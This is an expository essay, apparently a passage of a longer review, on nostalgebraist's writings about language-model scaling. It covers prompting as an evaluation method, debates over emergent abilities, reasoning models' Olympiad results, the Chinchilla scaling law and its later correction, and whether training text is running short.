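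When a person searches for a better prompt, the test also measures that person's skill, not just the model's. One LessWrong commenter defended few-shot prompts for this reason, arguing that they require no special cleverness and so allow fair comparisons between tasks. In contrast, a prompt that gets a model to prove a famous theorem is worthless if the prompt already contains the proof.

The main example was a comparison with BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3. On most tasks, GPT-3 prompted with solved examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large. Nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores showed, or the added size had contributed almost nothing. In nostalgebraist's view, no one knew which was true, and no amount of prompting could settle the question.

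Nostalgebraist corrected this in the November notes, having written the draft without reading a March 2021 paper that introduced P-tuning. This method replaces some of a prompt's words with numbers adjusted during training. With it, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size on the SuperGLUE tests. The result supports the complaint about prompting, since a better way of drawing out the models' abilities removed most of their apparent disadvantage. How much GPT-3 had gained from its size remained unclear, because nostalgebraist knew of no such test on a model that large.

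Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning might also fail to reach an ability the model has. Nostalgebraist replied that every test has this limit. A student who knows the material can easily fail a mathematics exam, but one who doesn't know it will almost never get full marks. Ecological evaluation differs in that the optimisation process misses a possible gain whenever a useful ability goes unused. This is a good reason to expect fewer missed abilities, though not a guarantee. Fine-tuning can also overstate what the model could already do, by teaching it something new. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because adjusting only the bias terms, a small fraction of the parameters, gave the benefits of full fine-tuning. That suggests the training mostly brings out patterns the model could already recognise.

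Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning used for ChatGPT, later made the problem much smaller. In *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* (September 2024), nostalgebraist described it as a "meta" form of ecological evaluation, which nostalgebraist had not foreseen in the 2021 draft. Because the tuned model generalises to tasks it was not trained on, a plain request is a much fairer test of it than a prompt was of GPT-3.

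### Scale as the removal of noise

Nostalgebraist thought larger models write better mainly because size removes noise from abilities that small models already have, and argued for this from the shape of the loss function. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Raising p from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising it from 90% to 91% lowers it by 0.01. A model therefore lowers its loss most by improving where it is worst. On this view, each skill should become passable in small models and then improve slowly as models grow, without the stages people expect from watching children learn.

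This shows which improvements lower the loss most, but not how much capacity each one requires. Adding long numbers may require a procedure for carrying digits, and learning only half of it may barely lower the loss. Arithmetic was the only sudden improvement nostalgebraist knew of when writing the draft.

nostalgebraist's experience with the Tumblr bot supported the same view. The bot's model had grown from 774 million parameters to 1.5, 2.7 and then 6.1 billion, and nostalgebraist could hardly notice each step or name any one thing the bot had learned from it. The bot seemed a little smarter overall because its text made sense for longer. By then nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples, which was more experience than most participants in the debate had, but these were still one reader's impressions of fairly small models.

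In the presidents experiment, nostalgebraist tried to show the same continuity with numbers. OpenAI had asked models of different sizes who the first and second US presidents were. Models with about 100 million parameters favoured George Washington for both, and OpenAI reported that models with 3 billion understood the order. Nostalgebraist instead gave models a list of presidents with their dates in office and recorded the probability of the first token of each new name. The small GPT-2 models gave the correct token a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely tokens, so a test that counts only the first choice would miss this partial ability.

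The result illustrates how a coarse measure can create an apparent stage. It is weaker evidence that the small models had learned the order of the presidents, because there have been fewer than fifty and several share a first name. A model that had learned only the names would often have the right token in its top ten. The author also warned that the results might not carry over to other prompts, and left the section unfinished.

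Nostalgebraist expected larger models to fail less often but just as absurdly. In one GPT-3 sample, an accurate encyclopedia entry on the sixth Harry Potter film turned into an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and then appears alive in a hospital, and ended as a bland review recommending the film. Nostalgebraist predicted that with GPT-4, Dumbledore would "die and be reborn a little less often". A later clarification limited this prediction to contradictions within the text a model can process at once, since no model can stay consistent with text outside that limit.

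That forecast was very safe, because a single contradiction from GPT-4 would confirm it. The stronger claim was that the remaining mistakes would be as senseless as before. In *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?* (March 2025), nostalgebraist still thought language models made many strange errors that a person with similar knowledge would not.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

janus, the researcher whose prompting experiments the draft praised, accepted much of it but defended the fourth step. Many tasks are useful only if every part succeeds. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, janus calculated that 90% accuracy per step gives a success rate of about 0.003%, 99% gives about 37%, and 99.9% gives about 90%. Steady progress on single steps can therefore turn a useless system into a reliable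 one over a fairly short range of model sizes. In experiments by janus and collaborators, larger models were dramatically better at solving mathematics problems in several steps, while their accuracy in a single step rose more gradually.

Nostalgebraist had not considered this argument before, and asked why the quality of ordinary writing improves so smoothly if a model writes one token at a time. One answer was that an odd word rarely ruins a text outright. Another was that even small models choose an acceptable token almost every time, so they are already past the range in which pⁿ rises steeply. The argument applies only when a model passes through that range as it grows. But Nostalgebraist accepted that this must happen at some point for any task with many steps, and suggested that it might explain the jump in arithmetic.

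This concession matters more than it seemed in the exchange, because the draft had used smooth improvement as a reason to expect no important new abilities, and janus showed that smooth improvement can produce them. Someone who needs a finished proof or a working program cares about pⁿ, however gradually p has risen. Another reply in the thread called an apparent switch between lacking an ability and having it "almost always an artifact of the map", because performance usually rises gradually from chance level before anyone notices. Even if that is true, the practical change can still be abrupt.

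The November notes added evidence against the draft. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests, were presented in May 2021, but nostalgebraist had not known of them. Scores on two of the four example tasks improved smoothly with model size, while scores on the other two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. The average score over all tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though this depends on which tasks the set contains. A LessWrong reviewer later wrote that performance seemed to have jumped on around 25% of the tasks with Google's PaLM, which has about 500 billion parameters.

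Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the choice of score. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, instead of requiring every digit to be right, the sudden gains became gradual. This is close to the presidents argument and consistent with janus's arithmetic. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. Their result counts against the claim that every skill improves gradually from small models upwards.

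### The forecast about reasoning

The draft's forecast that little would come of the models' abstract reasoning was wrong. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students, and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Gemini's, as Google DeepMind (2025) reports in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad*.

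Each Olympiad problem requires a full proof, so a model cannot succeed by producing text that only sounds like an argument. In the draft, nostalgebraist had expected larger models to stay weak at making valid arguments.

These results do not isolate the effect of size, which was the draft's subject. Current systems also depend on reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems, and on writing out long reasoning before answering. Size alone seems to have produced smaller gains. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the original GPT-4 gained little from extra computation when answering. In *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka suggests that GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 met a muted response in 2025 partly because their developers had not explicitly trained them to reason.

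A defender of the draft could therefore say that it doubted only pretraining, and that developers needed a further method. That defence has some force against the fourth step as written, which ties intelligence to falling loss. But it does not cover the forecast, which was about larger future language models and what would come of their reasoning.

Other sceptics later made similar forecasts. *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025, predicted that longer written reasoning would probably not enable AI to solve mathematics, but acknowledged that its other predictions might be invalid if it did.

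### A generator and a critic

janus had asked nostalgebraist why little would come of the models' reasoning. The answer drew on introspection. In the author's own thinking, a "babbler" produces a stretch of inner monologue that sounds plausible, and a "critic" then checks whether it makes sense, looks for counterexamples and usually rejects it. The babbler tries again. GPT seemed to have only the babbler. By the time a bad argument was long enough to recognise, the model had already written it, and every later token had to follow from it. The author took this as weak evidence that a language model would work better inside a larger program that was not itself a language model.

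The second reason concerned the transformer models themselves, which nostalgebraist suspected mostly store their training text in compressed form and blend the passages that resemble the prompt. They seemed badly suited to search and other tasks with many dependent steps, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and even simple procedures can use up several. Nostalgebraist expected this weakness to stay hidden for a long time while the models' imitation of reasoning kept improving.

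Reasoning models fit the first part of this account well. They write a draft, check it, and can abandon it before giving an answer. Written reasoning also eases the limit on layers. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (September 2024), nostalgebraist explained that a model can pass an intermediate result to its next step of computation by writing it down. Identical dots do not have the same effect, because they carry no information from one step to the next.

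Nostalgebraist was slower to expect models to correct themselves. The post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, published the same month, argued that instruction-tuned models rarely admit mistakes because they are trained to write like an ideal expert, who would not have made the mistake. A model may then treat something it made up as reliable information. A commenter pointed to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which in one published example began to state a fact it had not yet worked out, stopped, and went back to derive it.

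But these models do not have the separate critic that the author described. The programmer antirez points out that DeepSeek's R1, an openly available reasoning model, is still a plain next-token predictor with no explicit symbolic component. The same network writes the drafts and the criticism, and a rejected draft stays in the text it reads. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning was enough to give R1-Zero, a version of R1, similar ability without any worked examples from people. An outside program acts as the critic mainly during training, when a reward function accepts or rejects the model's answers. In mathematics, proof checkers can also act as outside critics after training by verifying proofs that a model writes in a formal language.

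A critic of that kind is much harder to build for essays and fiction. In the 2025 post *when will LLMs become human-level bloggers?*, nostalgebraist credited the models with "seriously impressive math and coding chops" but found almost nothing they wrote worth reading for its own sake. Nostalgebraist doubted that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding puzzles would fix this, and listed the difficulty of measuring quality with a program among the likely reasons for slow progress in fiction. In 2021, by contrast, nostalgebraist had expected fluent writing to stay well ahead of reasoning.

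## 2022: The Chinchilla scaling law and the supply of text

In the 2021 draft, nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling as developers added computing power and data. In "chinchilla's wild implications", published in July 2022, nostalgebraist asked where the data would come from. This account of the post relies on two later papers. *Chinchilla scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research group Epoch AI, describes the post as using numbers from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data for larger models. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) summarises it as an argument that high-quality training data would soon become a bottleneck.

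That warning depends on three claims: that lack of data held back the models of 2022 more than lack of size did, that text would run short, and that a shortage would slow progress. The evidence is strongest for the first.

### Why DeepMind trained a smaller model

OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that developers should use most of any new computing power to make models larger. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on slightly less text.

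In 2020, nostalgebraist drew attention to an inconsistency that OpenAI had reported in these laws. One law gave the lowest loss that any model could reach with a given amount of data. Another gave the loss for a given computing budget, spent as OpenAI advised. Under that advice, data grew so slowly with the budget that the second law eventually predicted a loss below the minimum given by the first. OpenAI's explanation, which nostalgebraist found convincing, was that larger models learn more from each token the first time they read it, but the amount they can learn from each token is limited. Once a model learns nearly all of it, only more text will help. Nostalgebraist expected this to happen a little beyond GPT-3's scale and developers to shift their spending from model size to data.

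Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the shift was already overdue. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and looked for the split between size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget. They did this in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and picked out the best result at every budget.
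- They fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model. At each budget the loss fell and then rose again as the models grew, with a clear minimum in between.
- They fitted a formula to all the results.

All three methods indicated that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about 3.2 times larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it during training, and results are best when the decline ends at about the same time as training. OpenAI had used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. Most of OpenAI's models were also much smaller than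 those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

DeepMind then tested the finding by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as many tokens, 1.4 trillion. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. Chinchilla also used a newer training algorithm, so the extra text may not explain the whole gain, and DeepMind made only this one comparison at large scale. Other laboratories have since found similar proportions of tokens to parameters, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, though the best ratio depends on the quality of the text. The review *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches that GPT-3 and its contemporaries had too little data for their size.

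### The formula and its correction

The formula DeepMind fitted is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss from the entropy of text alone. The next term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for having finite data.

The following calculation uses the published formulas and is not in the post. Gopher has a predicted loss of 1.993, including about 0.05 from its limited size and about 0.25 from its limited data. Chinchilla has a predicted loss of 1.937, including about 0.08 from size and about 0.16 from data. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by about 0.03, while the extra text lowered it by about 0.09.

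In the formula, an infinitely large model has no penalty for finite size. Trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, it would still have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. If the formula were exact, no model of any size could have matched Chinchilla on the amount of text that developers were then using.

The formula was not exact. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of DeepMind's results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One cause was rounding. DeepMind's estimate of the exponent for data was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the penalty for data by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. The other was a mistake in the fitting procedure, which made the program stop before it had found the best values. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The corrected formula is

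L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The revised formula gives an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla and close to the results of its other two methods. The original formula gave about 70. The table shows the predicted losses under each set of constants.

| Model | Published formula | Same fit without rounding | Corrected formula |
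|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.993 | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model, 300 billion tokens | 1.941 | 1.914 | 1.949 |

The comparison with the infinitely large model reverses, even if only the rounding is undone. The original result was fragile because it depended on a difference of 0.004 and a formula fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters. The constants are still uncertain. In the corrected formula, the standard error of the number above D is more than half the number. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of the difficulties in estimating such formulas, points out that DeepMind chose the starting points for its search by rule of thumb.

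The argument that Gopher lacked data holds without the infinite model. Under the corrected formula, Gopher's penalty for limited data is 0.132 and its penalty for limited size is 0.050. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so adding 1% to the parameters takes about as much extra compute as adding 1% to the text. For Gopher, the extra text would have lowered the loss nearly three times as much. For Chinchilla, the two would have helped about equally, as they should in a well-balanced model. A finite model trained on 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla's predicted loss, but it would have needed about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

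So lack of data did hold back the large models of the time more than lack of size. But the developers had chosen how much data to use, so this does not show that text was scarce. DeepMind took Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens from the same collection it used for Gopher. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and DeepMind's own selection of web pages 1.24 times, but used only about a fifth of the news articles and an eighth of the code.

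### How much text there is

If training data must grow in proportion to model size, the demand for text rises quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

In 2020, nostalgebraist had doubted that text could supply even a small part of this. Nostalgebraist treated Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as practically all the text there was, and put it at 410 billion tokens, which is the size of the portion OpenAI kept for GPT-3 after filtering. Nostalgebraist concluded that training on text alone would not stay productive much beyond GPT-3, and that a noticeably smarter GPT-4 would have to learn from other material, such as images. In the comments, nostalgebraist argued that large specialised sources such as GitHub help mainly in their own fields, whereas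 a general web crawl covers many fields without special effort. A reader replied that GitHub also covers many fields, because it records a great deal of human life besides source code.

Later estimates of the stock are far larger. Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at about 130 trillion tokens, more than 300 times the figure nostalgebraist had used. For the whole indexed web, they multiplied the estimated number of pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page and got 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is of poor quality. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on between 10% and 40% of it without making their models much worse. They also allowed for developers using the same text several times, which roughly cancels the loss from filtering and gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion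 tokens.

The largest known training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that a single model would use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. This would happen about a year sooner if developers trained models on much more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. Many do, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on nearly 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

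According to Fortune (2024), the group had first predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, then chose a later date partly because developers had learned to get more from the text they had. The first forecast and nostalgebraist's warning, made in the same year, both underestimated how much good text developers could extract from the web.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Training sets kept growing after Chinchilla, but the published figures for 2026 are no higher than those for 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of two new models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, about 110 times as many as Gopher used. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion and *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion, while the Japanese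 project behind *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) aimed for about 20 trillion.

If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion by 2026, and none of these sets comes close. A shortage of good text could explain this, but developers may also have favored better text over more text, or spent their computing power elsewhere. The largest sets may also be secret, since OpenAI and Google did not disclose the figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

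A rough calculation suggests that developers may have used most of the text that is easy to collect. If 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is good enough to train on, it contains between 13 and 52 trillion such tokens, and DeepSeek's training set falls in the middle of that range. The indexed web may hold about four times as much text as Common Crawl, so developers have not exhausted the supply. The Kimi K2 report describes high-quality human text as increasingly limited and gives this as a reason to learn more from each token.

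The shortage is clearest outside English, and nostalgebraist's warning has already come true for Japanese and Korean. The LLM-jp team gathered Japanese text as broadly as it could and prioritized quantity. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a model designed mainly for Korean, calls the scarcity of good Korean text a fundamental challenge.

### Repeated and synthetic text

One response to scarcity is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, extended the Chinchilla formula to cover this. They found that repetition helps, but that each further pass over the text is worth less. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) sets out the idea as a sum. If U is the number of different tokens, E the number of passes and δ the share of value lost with each pass, then the training is worth

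D′ = U · (1 − (1 − δ)^E)/δ

fresh tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that each pass is worth 10% less than the one before. Four passes over a trillion tokens would then be worth about 3.4 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of passes would ever be worth more than 10 trillion. Repetition therefore stretches the supply by a limited factor. From the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, Villalobos and colleagues took a factor of up to five as realistic.

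Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code let developers scale about twice as far on a fixed supply of ordinary text. This supports the reader who had defended GitHub as training text, at least for moderate amounts of code.

Changing the training method might save more data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) notes that computing power grows much faster than the supply of web text, and examines how to train when text is the only limit. The best method discouraged the model from memorising its training text and combined the predictions of several separately trained models, and it needed about a fifth as much data as the baseline. A single model an eighth of the size of the combination, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from combining models. These experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's training set, so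 the prediction that the savings will persist at larger scales is an extrapolation. Research on the subject continued into October 2026, when *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) appeared.

Developers can also have models write the text. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought the evidence on whether this works was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on model output can drift towards uniform, unrealistic text, though mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Results were better in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the output and discard mistakes. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Hiring people to write would be far harder. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

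Synthetic text has since become common in training data. Solar Open's developers prepared about 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion generated by other models, and the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. This shows that developers can use a great deal of synthetic text in a working model, but not that the supply is unlimited, because the models that generated the text had learned from human writing.

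### Whether a shortage slows progress

Villalobos and colleagues expected the supply of human text to stop supporting growth by the end of the decade, but thought developers would probably find a solution. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stop scaling. Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on both Epoch AI studies, was more pessimistic in an interview with Fortune, calling the problem "a serious bottleneck" because scaling had probably been the most important way of improving models.

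Reasoning models' results in mathematics show that progress has not stopped. This is only weak evidence against nostalgebraist's warning, since the leading developers have not yet had to do without new text. Better evidence is that much of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which need comparatively little human-written text.

After pretraining DeepSeek-V4, for example, its developers trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, using worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. They then trained one model to imitate all the specialists. They also attribute substantial gains to longer reasoning before the answer. The smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models has less than a fifth of the parameters of the larger, but did about as well on reasoning tasks when it could write at greater length. The computing power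 used for longer answers replaced some of the benefit developers once got from a larger model.

Developers rarely publish the cost of each training stage, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how far spending has moved away from pretraining. Pretraining still matters with the newer methods. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a programming model whose developers took an existing model, continued its pretraining on a large collection made up mostly of code, and then used reinforcement learning. Their tests on a smaller model linked more of this pretraining to better results after reinforcement learning. The smaller DeepSeek model still did worse on tests of knowledge, however long it reasoned. A shortage of text would therefore probably most harm models' knowledge of subjects that people have written little about. It would probably do less harm to their progress in mathematics and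 programming, where a program can check the answers.
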